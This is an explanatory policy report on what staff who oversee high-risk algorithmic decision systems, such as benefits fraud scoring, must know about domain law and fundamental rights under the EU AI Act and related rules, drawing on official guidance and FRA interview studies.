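# Training requirements for staff who oversee algorithmic systems: fundamental-rights expertise and specialised supervisory units

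## The people who oversee algorithmic systems

Public authorities and companies use algorithmic systems, programs that score, rank or sort people, to help decide who receives a benefit, who gets a job interview and whom the police question. Errors can deprive people of income or liberty. Laws in Europe and elsewhere therefore require trained people to oversee these systems; the main one in the European Union is the AI Act, in force since August 2024. It is not yet settled what these overseers need to know about the law of their field and the rights of those affected, or whether training, specialised teams or outside experts can supply that knowledge.

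A hypothetical benefits office shows how the work is divided. Someone applies for unemployment benefit. A program that the agency bought from a software company combines demographic, behavioural and financial data into a score for the likelihood of fraud. A caseworker sees a high score and has to decide whether to pay or to hold the payment and investigate. Months later, an official from a national regulator inspects the agency and asks how the program works, who monitors its scores and what happened to the applicants who scored high. The program closely matches an example that the European Commission gives, in *Essential Services*, of systems under the Act's strictest rules.

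The caseworker is an overseer, someone who watches the outputs of an algorithmic system their organisation uses and can correct or stop the system. The visiting official works for a regulator, a public authority that supervises the organisations making or using such systems. The terms for these organisations come from the Act's definitions in *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes online. The software company is the provider because it developed the system and placed it on the market under its own name. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. An agency that builds a system for itself and puts it into service is both provider and deployer.

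The scoring program is also a high-risk AI system, the category that carries the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses. In the wording that the civil-liberties group Statewatch reproduces in *Annex I*, these include systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system stays in the category even if a person makes the final decision. The European Commission counts a program that only flags sickness-benefit claims for a caseworker as high-risk, because the flag determines which claims face further scrutiny, delay or suspension. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a briefing for employers, reports that the Commission takes the same approach to hiring tools in its draft guidance.

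The Commission classifies a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim, but exempts one that only retrieves facts, such as the applicant's age, so long as the caseworker reviews them. The distinction is based on legal judgement, which overseers also need in order to disagree with a system's output.

### What each group can see and do

The caseworker has the applicant's file, the score and perhaps some explanation of it, and she can telephone the applicant. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that she can interpret the output, override it or stop the system. She normally cannot see other people's scores. Her employer has more information. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to keep the logs it controls for at least six months and to tell applicants that a high-risk system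 plays a part in their case. The deployer must also suspend the system, and alert the regulator and the provider or distributor, when it has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or rights, which depends on someone noticing the risk.

Regulators' staff seldom meet an applicant, but they can examine the program itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the national regulators that enforce the Act, known as market surveillance authorities, have full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. They can get the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the Act, and have found tests based on the data and documents insufficient.

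The authority that does this work varies by field. Financial supervisors cover banks. For police, migration and court systems, member states must choose a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions. The article specifies no particular authority for benefits. Germany has made its Federal Network Agency the central authority, as Legal 500 reports. That agency's older work is in telecommunications, energy and post, so its staff presumably start with less of the fundamental-rights expertise that the European Commission's *Article 70* requires than the staff of a data protection authority would.

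Equality bodies, ombudsmen and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights have narrower access to system documentation. They are often called Article 77 bodies, after the provision that grants this access. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, required them to make their requests under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. They keep any powers they hold under other laws.

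A caseworker may notice that the program has misapplied a rule on part-time earnings in one file, but never learn that it scores one nationality higher than the rest. An analyst at the regulator who has the test data could find the difference in scores but not know about the misapplied rule.

### Approving decisions and overseeing a system

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that a caseworker does not oversee a program just because nobody gets paid until she signs. They classify human involvement in a running system by what would happen if the person did nothing. Someone is "in the loop" if no decision can be made without them, however routine their approval becomes. Baum and Laux compare this role to a gate. Someone is "on the loop" if the system produces its decisions anyway but the person can prevent, change or override them, a role they compare to a switch. A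 small design change can move a person from one role to the other, for example if a program that used to wait for approval now allows a short time for a veto and then acts.

On this account, oversight belongs to people who are in a position to switch the system off, but that position is not enough. They must also be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. Someone who clicks "approve" on every file without exercising judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing the system.

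Baum and Laux argue that a perfunctory human step may be enough to avoid Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, because the wording of the article covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". Such a step cannot provide the effective oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for. However, the EU's Court of Justice held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so a later human signature does not always take a decision outside Article 22.

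Baum and Laux's proposal is conceptual. They chose not to survey the literature, and their categories don't measure how many signatures are given without real review. The categories do help to classify the caseworker's roles in the benefits case. She is a gate for the payment, much like the judge in one of their examples, who weighs a reoffending score alongside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. She is not a gate for the flag, because the program raises it without her and she can only lift it afterwards. If the agency also asks her to watch the program for faults, she holds two roles, and Baum and Laux expect this to lead to conflicts of interest, too much reliance on the machine and a loss of critical distance.

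Where nobody else can provide oversight, they suggest dividing it into layers. Frontline staff watch individual decisions, while other people review patterns across many decisions and check compliance with the law. A specialised unit, a standing team whose main work is overseeing algorithmic systems or one kind of case those systems handle, could do these reviews and checks. They also suggest designing the system to show staff where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

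Front-line staff still need independent judgement when there are several layers of oversight. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could reach the same judgement without the system, and they give the example of an intensive care clinician whose sense of danger has gradually come to follow the warning system's models. That clinician can still override an alert, but would be judging it partly by the system's own standards. The same could happen to a caseworker who has spent years learning from scores what a fraudulent file looks like. Knowing benefits law would give her, at least in principle, a standard that did not come from the system.

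### Four meanings of "training"

Whether a course would give her that standard depends on what it teaches. "Training" for overseers can mean any of four kinds of knowledge:

- Knowledge of the system covers what the score measures, which data feed it, how often it errs and how to override it.
- Knowledge of human error in using it concerns the user's own habits, above all automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated output.
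- Knowledge of domain rules means the substantive and procedural law of the field. In the benefits office this includes who qualifies, what counts as income, what proof the agency may demand and how long it may hold a payment.
- Knowledge of rights risks means recognising how the system could infringe fundamental rights, the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They include non-discrimination, data protection, the presumption of innocence and an effective remedy against a wrongful decision.

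People easily confuse knowing the rules for deciding a case with knowing about discrimination, but the two help staff catch different errors. A caseworker may apply the income rules perfectly in every file and still miss that the program sends her mostly the files of single mothers. Someone who has learned about indirect discrimination in general terms may be unable to tell whether a gap in an applicant's records breaks any rule.

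Guidance on training tends to cover the system in the most detail. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, has a training list that begins with how the system works, examples of its failures, the procedures staff should follow and the tools for regaining control. The list also includes the purpose of the human task, criteria for judging decisions that have no clear right answer, and tailoring the training to what each trainee already knows. No item names the law of the field or fundamental rights, though the criteria for discretionary decisions could include both. The EDPS treats expertise separately, as something the person should already have, and gives radiology and finance as examples. The omission of law matters for a benefits agency because a caseworker's expertise is largely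 legal.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

The Act does not yet require deployers to assign trained overseers. The European Parliament and Council postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as benefits, hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They cited delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

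The Act's duties apply to high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only once their design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The benefits agency could therefore run an unchanged scoring program for more than three years from now before the oversight duty applied. The Act sets no deadline for a private employer's unchanged hiring tool.

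Other parts of the Act are already binding. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the provision on AI literacy (a basic understanding of AI and its risks among staff) has applied since February 2025, and member states had to designate their regulators by August 2025. Under the amended literacy duty, organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

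Because of this timetable, as of the end of 2026 nobody has observed a deployer working with the Act's oversight duty in force. Research on caseworkers, police officers and recruiters describes people working under other laws or only internal rules.

### What the evidence can show

Legal texts and official guidance show what lawmakers expect staff to know, but not whether staff know it. Interviews are better evidence of that, because they show which rights and rules people mention when a researcher asks about their work. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts. Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment* reports 38 interviews across five countries and five fields. A sample of that size can reveal gaps in knowledge but not how common they are, and a person who talks well about discrimination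 may still overlook it in a file.

Experiments can isolate causes. The EDPS describes one by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some participants saw an AI system's recommendations and others did not, and the researchers used two systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. Comparing the groups shows how the recommendations affected people's choices. A similar experiment could test a training course by giving it to only one of two groups. But participants in an experiment face no backlog, and usually no manager who will ask why they overrode the system.

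Field studies and audits examine how staff oversee systems under the pressures of real work. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show whether officers agreed out of habit or after careful thought. To find out, researchers would need to know how officers responded when the system was wrong. Polish job centres used a program from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups, and advisers had the authority to override it. But advisers also had too little training, heavy workloads, unclear guidance and, in some offices, managers who discouraged or forbade overrides. Because these problems occurred together, researchers cannot tell from this case what better training alone would have changed.

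Case reports on a single institution can examine a failure or a specialised unit in detail, and they are best at uncovering causes that a researcher would not have thought to test. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used automated income matching to issue welfare debt notices between 2016 and 2019, is a reason not to put too much weight on staff knowledge. According to the EDPS, staff knew enough to override the system and in theory had the power to do so, but management pressed them for volume. One scandal is a poor guide to how often this happens, and reports that institutions write about their own units are slanted towards success.

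Continuity is the hardest aspect of oversight to document. Researchers would need to observe the same office repeatedly over years to see whether oversight stays competent as software changes, trained staff leave and skills fade, but most interviews and experiments capture a single occasion.

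## What laws and official guidance require them to know

The AI Act has one sentence on training for staff who oversee high-risk systems at a deployer such as a benefits agency. Article 26(2), in the text published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It does not specify what the training must cover or mention fundamental rights. The regulator's staff who may inspect the agency must meet a longer list of expertise requirements, which includes fundamental rights.

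Other laws cover some of the same people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions in which no human takes a meaningful part. The EU's Platform Work Directive has an oversight article for companies that hand out work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing firms. Outside the EU, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets training rules for federal departments. The provisions differ on five points:

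| Provision | People covered | Knowledge named | Fundamental rights named | Authority and protection | How an organisation shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Anyone operating or using AI for a provider or deployer | AI literacy | No | None | Measures that support learning; no set level |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers of high-risk systems, through the provider's design | The system's capacities and limits, automation bias, how to interpret outputs | Yes, in the aim of oversight | Means to override and stop the system | The provider's technical documentation |
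| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Overseers of high-risk systems | None specified | No | Authority and support; no protection from reprisal | No method specified |
| AI Act, Article 70(3) | Regulators' staff | AI, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, standards, legal requirements | Yes | Independence of the authority | Yearly assessment by the member state |
| GDPR, Article 22, as regulators read it | People who review an automated output before a decision with serious effects | Competence to make the decision | Not in the test itself | Authority to change the decision | Evidence that the review is real |
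| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | People who oversee a platform's automated decisions | None specified | Equal treatment, as a subject of evaluation | Power to override; protection from dismissal and discipline | Evaluation at least every two years |
| Canada's directive | Federal staff who work with automated decision systems | The system's design and functions | Not in the training rule | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Proof of completed training at the highest level |

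### What remains of the literacy duty

The amendment of July 2026 postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. It also rewrote Article 4, the literacy duty, which applies to every AI system, whether high-risk or not. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy".

During the negotiations, a Council of the EU document proposed moving the duty from organisations to the member states and the Commission, on the ground that a single rule for all organisations was ineffective. In the final text, the European Parliament and Council kept the duty with providers and deployers, but accepted that a strict duty did not suit all of them and burdened smaller firms in particular. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, classifies the result as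 an obligation of means, as opposed to a purely voluntary model. An agency would presumably breach the article if it offered its staff nothing, but not if they took a reasonable course and learned little.

Even an effective course might not cover the law. The Act's definition of AI literacy, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the skills and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The rights it mentions are those that providers, deployers and affected people have under the Act itself. A caseworker could therefore meet the definition without having heard of indirect discrimination or the rules on part-time earnings.

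Article 4 requires organisations to consider the people on whom they will use a system, so a course for benefits staff that ignored claimants would be hard to defend. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member-state representatives, must recommend common objectives, which may add more detail. The European Parliament and Council suggest general frameworks as possible models, including one for digital skills in the whole population and one for AI literacy in schools, but neither is likely to provide training in benefits law.

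### Reading rights into Article 26

Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence, which can be read to include knowledge of fundamental rights because of the purpose of oversight. Article 14(2), as published by the European Commission, requires oversight to aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A caseworker who cannot recognise such a risk can do little to prevent it. On this reading, an agency that trains her only on the software has not given her the necessary competence.

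A deployer could argue that Article 14 of the EU AI Act already lists what overseers need. The system must enable them to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Every item concerns the system or the user's reliance on it. If legislators had wanted overseers to know about fundamental rights, they could have said so, as they did for regulators' staff. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider indicates. The provider's instructions may therefore shape much of the training, and a software company probably knows its program better than a country's benefits law.

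The reading based on purpose seems stronger, partly because the list itself depends on legal knowledge. If the program gives high scores to people whose earnings vary from month to month, only someone who knows how the law treats irregular earnings would see that as an anomaly. The duty does not yet apply, so no court has had to choose between the two readings. The Commission may settle the question first, since the July 2026 amendment requires it to issue guidelines on provisions including Article 26.

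Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The benefits agency would have to identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific harms they might suffer and the oversight measures it will use, then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. It would be sensible for the agency to turn the list of harms into training material, but the article does not require it to show the assessment to the caseworker. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool does not have to carry out an assessment, because the duty applies to private deployers only if they provide public services or use certain credit and insurance systems.

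The Act repeats the wording of Article 26 for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" must separately verify a match before a deployer acts on it. The requirement doesn't mention skill in comparing faces or knowledge of criminal procedure, so two people with the same gap in their training could confirm the same mistake. EU or national law may also waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

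### The longer list for regulators' staff

The amended Article 70(3), as published by the European Commission, is far more specific. Each member state must ensure that its authorities always have enough staff with an in-depth understanding of fundamental rights, AI, data and computing, privacy, cybersecurity, and health and safety risks, and with knowledge of existing standards and legal requirements. A similar rule covers notifying authorities, which approve the bodies that certify high-risk systems. A questionnaire that appears to come from the European Commission asks member states how these authorities meet the requirement for expertise in information technology, AI and law, "including the supervision of fundamental rights".

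The Act names rights expertise only for the officials who may later inspect a benefits office. Article 26(2) does not name it for the office's caseworkers, which is odd because they deal directly with the applicants whose payments are on hold. A practical explanation is that Article 26 also covers hospitals, banks and small employers, and one list of required expertise would not have fitted them all. One list can suit regulators more easily because there are fewer of them and they apply the same Act.

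Article 70(3) refers to "legal requirements" in general and does not mention the rules specific to the fields a regulator supervises, so an authority could comply without anyone who knows benefits law. It also seems to describe the staff as a group, so one lawyer who understands discrimination and twenty engineers who don't might satisfy it, depending on what counts as a sufficient number.

Member states must assess these requirements every year and update them if necessary. Every two years they must also report to the Commission on the authorities' funding and staff, and say whether these are adequate. The Act requires more checking here than it does for overseers' training, but the states are assessing their own provision. As of 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had clearly designated authorities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

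### The Dutch test of a meaningful review

Article 22 of the GDPR does not restrict decisions in which a person takes a meaningful part, so organisations have a reason to show that their reviewers are competent. Under European guidelines on the article, token involvement is not enough, and the reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, requires overseers, whom it calls assessors, to have the knowledge and skills to make the decision themselves. They must also have a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. The draft's questions for organisations include whether their assessors could make the decision without the algorithm. A caseworker who did not know benefits law would fail that test, so the draft is one of the clearest official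 demands that overseers know the rules of their field.

The draft's examples show why the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks this knowledge matters. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary amount look like a sign of fraud. A program may flag an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address. Almost anyone would notice the comma, but only someone who knows that the law lets some people keep their address secret would see why the field might be blank.

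The draft also suggests training overseers on how a request for more information affects the person concerned, on alternatives to contacting that person, and on when an investigation is useful. This is close to training in rights, though the draft does not use that term. Elsewhere it says overseers should take account of the person's interests, including risks to fundamental rights. It warns that organisational interests can interfere with this, and gives the example of an insurance intermediary that tells its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often.

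One person may not be able to master both the decision and the technology, particularly in medicine. For such cases, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes a "team-in-the-loop", in which decision-makers work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. The benefits agency could pair its caseworkers with an analyst. The AI Act permits this, since it refers to "natural persons" in the plural, but it does not specify how a team should divide the necessary competence.

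The draft also warns that people may distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are (algorithmic aversion) and that they bring biases of their own. To see whether overseers have room to exercise judgement, an organisation can have them decide several cases before the algorithm gives any input, then compare their decisions with the algorithm's output. The draft calls this cognitive forcing. Overseers who decide differently on their own but then agree with every output are probably deferring to the algorithm, though the disagreement does not show who was right.

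The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens issued its final guidance in July 2025, after the consultation, and announced it in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a government notice, lists preventing unintentional exclusion or discrimination among the aims of the human intervention it describes.

The authority has since relied on the guidance in dealing with the Dutch tax administration. In earlier legal advice (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024), it had accepted that public bodies may use algorithms to select people for checks without a specific law, but only if they investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassess it periodically and have a person meaningfully review what follows from a selection. Its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter explaining its request for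 a plan, repeats the conditions on discrimination and cites the guidance on human intervention.

In its response, the tax administration (Belastingdienst) says the authority doubted that the administration could show its selection criteria were objective and lawful, and found that it did not regularly investigate possible discrimination. The authority was also concerned that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration could not yet demonstrate it. The need to demonstrate intervention matters for training because an office with capable reviewers may still fall short if it keeps no evidence of what they know and do.

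### Protection in platform work and training tiers in Canada

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive uses much the same words as the AI Act. It requires the people who oversee a platform's automated decisions to have the competence, training and authority for the task, including for overriding decisions. Unlike Article 26 of the AI Act, it also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. A supervisor at a delivery company who reinstates a courier against the algorithm's recommendation could rely on that protection, while the benefits caseworker would have to look for it in general employment law.

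The directive, like the AI Act, does not specify what overseers should know. But platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part, and must cover working conditions and equal treatment where relevant. Someone on the staff therefore has to understand discrimination at work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is no record yet of how companies interpret the training requirement.

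In Canada, training requirements increase with a system's likely impact. A department assesses that impact, including effects on people's rights, and assigns the system to one of four levels. The lowest level requires no training. At level two, staff receive documentation on the system's design and functions. Level three adds mandatory training courses, and level four makes those courses recurrent and requires a way to verify completion. The level also determines the requirements for outside peer review.

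The main advantage of these tiers over "necessary competence" is that they are easy to check. Their weakness is that effects on rights help determine how much training staff get, but the training is about the system. An official handling level-four decisions may take the same course every year without studying the law that those decisions apply. Verification at that level also confirms that the official completed the training, not what she learned.

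### Guidance on expertise and intentions

The EDPS's TechDispatch briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers the overseer's personal qualities in more detail than any of these laws, though it does not interpret the law. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: overseers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system and "fitting intentions".

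Having fitting intentions means being committed to addressing risks while considering the interests of everyone the system affects. The EDPS expects overseers to strive for decisions that are fair and respect fundamental rights, and it recommends clear roles, ethics training and a culture of accountability to support this. It also notes that deadlines, cost limits and profit targets shape people's intentions at work. A daily quota, for example, could weaken even a conscientious caseworker's commitment.

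The EDPS's list of training topics is mostly about the system, but one item, on the purpose of the human task, bears on rights. It suggests that overseers might learn to watch especially for false positives or false negatives, depending on the context, and gives the examples of a bank that blocks a legitimate payment and a clinic that misses a cancer. In the benefits office, a false positive can leave someone without money for rent, while a false negative leads the agency to make an improper payment. To decide which error deserves more attention, staff have to know what the applicant is entitled to and how quickly she could get a wrong decision reversed.

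In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) turned its advice into a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Under the checklist, users of a system should receive mandatory onboarding on what it can and cannot do, including how it might fail. They should also practise on scenarios drawn from known failures and lessons learned. Other items cover ethical decision-making, automation bias and a course on oversight for top management. The management course is unusual because most training rules are aimed at users, even though senior managers set the quotas and decide what consequences users face for overriding the system.

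The checklist's heading on expertise requires users to be "qualified in the relevant domain", but the only item beneath it is an up-to-date competency matrix, a table of the qualities that an institution seeks for each job involving critical systems. The institution fills in the table itself, so it could tick the box whether it enters "three years of benefits law and training in non-discrimination" or "familiar with the software".

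The EDPS is firmer about authority. It says that overseers' job descriptions should state that they may override the system, and that a formal mechanism should let them halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal. The Platform Work Directive contains a similar protection. The EDPS checklist also covers rotating staff and reviewing oversight after an update, since a change to the system can make earlier training obsolete. The checklist isn't a formal compliance test, so an institution that ignores it breaks no rule.

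The Spanish AI supervision agency connects its advice more directly to the Act in its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). The guide came out of a pilot scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements with the authorities. It predates the July 2026 amendment, and the agency planned to update it afterwards. Its section on automation bias says that people who work with a high-risk system must be properly trained in the business process the system supports, because they evaluate the output and make the final decision.

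That offers a way to read domain rules into the Act's own list. In a benefits office, the business process is applying benefits law, and a caseworker who doesn't know that law has little basis for challenging a score that looks certain. The guide does not state this explicitly. Its training plan covers the system's design, the monitoring interface and the governance arrangements, including risk management. The plan has no separate item on fundamental rights, although the guide lists lawyers among the people who should belong to the governance structure. AESIA also wants trainees to be evaluated on whether they have absorbed the material, which goes further than Canada's proof of completion or the amended Article 4.

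The agency also recommends a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that produces deliberately wrong outputs, and the deployer switches it on to see whether staff notice. In one example, a system for granting aid to families proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official has to spot the mistake, mark it and enter the right range. AESIA would limit the mode to test environments, because using it in live operation could lead to real errors.

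### Should the law set criteria for overseers?

Official guidance treats expertise and intentions as conditions of effective oversight, but the binding texts leave both largely to the employer. The EDPS warns that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can produce unclear or insufficiently detailed obligations. Legislators could address this by setting criteria for overseers in law, covering what they must know about domain rules and rights, and perhaps the character they need for the work.

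The argument for knowledge criteria is that the present wording lets a deployer choose the cheapest training it can describe as "necessary". A poor choice harms applicants, who cannot see what training the caseworker had. Few people would let a hospital decide for itself whether the person checking an AI's reading of a scan needs to know radiology. Wrongly withholding a benefit can also do serious harm, and an untrained person may find the error just as hard to spot.

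Staff of Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, understood enough to override it, but their knowledge alone did not protect people. This is the main argument for requiring character as well as competence. The EDPS also cites the Joint Research Centre's experiment with hiring and lending professionals, who were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If people with relevant experience behave this way, a law that requires only competence omits something that affects the result.

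Nobody can inspect an overseer's intentions. A regulator could interview overseers, but they would soon learn the approved answers. It could measure how often they override the system, as the checklist recommends. But a low rate may mean that the system is accurate or that staff defer to it, and a high rate may come from good judgement, prejudice or distrust of machines. The cause may also lie outside the overseer. If a manager punishes overrides, for example, a character test for caseworkers tests the wrong people, and could even give the manager a pretext for removing a caseworker who objects too often.

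An alternative is to design institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be biased or mistaken. The EDPS describes one such proposal, Laux's (2023) "institutionalised distrust". Organisations would have to justify their use of a system, limit how long anyone holds a supervisory role, involve several people in decisions and define each body's mandate narrowly. Affected people could go to court, and organisations would publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Oversight would depend less on anyone's good character, but the people in each role would still need to know how to recognise a rights violation.

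Criteria for knowledge are easier to test because an examiner can give a caseworker files with known answers. The guidance includes several versions of this. The Spanish guide recommends planting errors, and the Dutch draft suggests comparing the decisions staff make unaided with the algorithm's output. The EDPS recommends periodic tests without the system as well as simulated anomalies, with a record of how quickly and accurately staff respond. Airport security already uses software that inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and shows the screener at once whether she caught them.

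These methods suit errors that are visible in a single case. The Spanish example would show whether an official knows the rules on family aid, but not whether she could recognise discrimination, because a wrong amount in one file does not show how the system treats a group. Testing that skill would require a batch of files in which the system had flagged one nationality more often than the evidence warranted. The test would also have to be given to whoever samples decision logs across the office, since a caseworker normally cannot see such a pattern.

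Some decisions have no agreed answer to test against. For example, two competent caseworkers may reasonably disagree about whether an applicant had a good excuse for missing a deadline. An examiner can still check whether each identified the relevant rule, considered the applicant's explanation and gave reasons, but the examiner then needs to be an expert in the field.

Cost will probably decide which kind of test organisations use. A regulator can quickly confirm that an agency has a training plan and a competency matrix, but these are weak evidence that staff would catch a mistake. Testing staff with planted errors provides better evidence, but someone has to design the errors and correct answers for each system, then replace them once staff recognise them. None of the EU provisions on overseers expressly requires a deployer to run such tests.

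## Interviews on which rights and rules staff recognise

The law largely leaves employers to decide what a competent overseer needs to know, so it matters which rights and rules their staff already recognise. The fullest evidence comes from FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the 26 interviewees from providers and deployers reported assessing risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. Most thought of data protection and many of discrimination, but few named the right most closely tied to decisions in their own field.

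The other 12 interviews were with experts, including academics, staff of human rights bodies and people who had previously worked on the systems. The interviews ran from summer 2024 to early 2025, before the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applied. FRA promised interviewees anonymity, and it describes the systems only in outline and does not compare countries. It had trouble finding people willing to talk, and those who agreed may have been more confident about their systems than those who refused.

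The study is indirect evidence about overseers, because FRA interviewed people from organisations that make or use the systems but does not report how many of them handled individual cases. Overseers often learn about a system from such people, through instructions and courses, so they are likely to pick up the same gaps in knowledge. But a caseworker with ten years' experience may know things about benefits law that her agency's project manager does not.

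### What people mentioned in each field

All six interviewees from providers and deployers of asylum systems raised bias, data protection or both, and five raised access to an effective remedy. Their systems analyse an applicant's dialect to check where they come from, search for information about countries of origin, or pick out security-related statements from hearings. Two people from providers saw no risk to the right to asylum. One provider of a dialect system said the same when prompted, but later accepted that the system's results might influence the decision. An expert said that if the system fails to recognise a dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying.

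Some asylum staff also had no way to learn from their mistakes. A deployer of the security system said that the authorities receiving its reports never sent feedback. Even with excellent training, staff there might not find out which of the statements they passed on had been harmless.

In education, the systems assess young children's reading. All five interviewees from providers and deployers mentioned bias, and four mentioned privacy or data protection. Nobody named the right to education, although several accepted that the system could misjudge a child. One deployer still acted to protect children's education, asking the provider to change the texts after noticing that children who spoke another language at home might score too low because they did not know certain words. Another deployer said that parents received a letter describing the AI analyses as "completely objective", which is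 unlikely to encourage them to question a score.

The four interviewees from providers and deployers in the employment sector had the most practice in looking for bias, mainly by gender, age, nationality and ethnicity. One deployer had replaced applicants' addresses with their distance from the workplace, because an address can reveal social class. Another had measured bias by gender and age, but this led to no new processes or policies. Nobody named the freedom to choose an occupation and the right to engage in work.

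Awareness was lowest in law enforcement. The only provider and one of the two deployers knew of no particular risk to fundamental rights. The other deployer, whose system assesses prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending, mentioned bias but said audits had found none. An expert said the same system appeared to systematically assign higher risk to Roma prisoners. Nobody named the presumption of innocence or the right of defence. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) connects the risks in this field to the imbalance of power between the authorities and individuals. The finding on awareness rests on only six interviews, three of them with experts, so it is weak evidence about police forces in general. FRA returned to policing in a 2026 study of biometrics.

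In public benefits, five of the eight people from providers and deployers raised discrimination without prompting, and five raised privacy or data protection. Some were alert to particular groups, noting, for example, that a transcription tool might work less well for someone whose disability affects their voice. One provider mentioned that people could lose income, but nobody named the right to social security and social assistance.

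Interviewees may know of rights they do not mention. When prompted, a deployer in education agreed that children's rights were relevant, and someone in public benefits accepted that other rights might be affected but said they lacked the knowledge to say more. The interviews therefore mainly show which rights come to mind first. That is still relevant to oversight, because a caseworker reading a file usually has nobody to suggest which rights to consider.

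### Comparison with 2020

FRA's *Getting the future right* (2020) drew on 91 interviews with public officials and company staff, and 10 with experts. It covered social benefits, predictive policing, health services and targeted advertising. All respondents knew about data protection issues. Most knew that AI could discriminate, but they rarely raised the subject themselves and few believed that their own system could discriminate. Many wrongly thought that a system could not discriminate if its data left out gender, age and ethnic origin. Other data, such as a postcode, can act as a proxy for those characteristics.

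By 2025, FRA found more awareness of discrimination, and some interviewees discussed proxies in detail. However, this awareness did not necessarily lead to better assessments or safeguards.

The two studies cannot show how much awareness rose, because they covered different fields. The earlier study's four fields did not include employment, where interviewees had the most experience with bias, so part of the apparent improvement may come from whom FRA interviewed. The law enforcement findings also do not suggest steady progress. In 2025, FRA reported that no respondent in that field raised privacy or data protection as a concern, although it was the one subject that everybody had known about in 2020.

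### What an overseer in each field needs to know

For each field, FRA lists nine to 14 rights that the systems could affect. Interviewees had not mentioned many of these, so FRA added them from its own legal analysis. It recommends that every assessment cover privacy and data protection, equality and non-discrimination, and the right to an effective remedy, along with the rights most relevant to the field.

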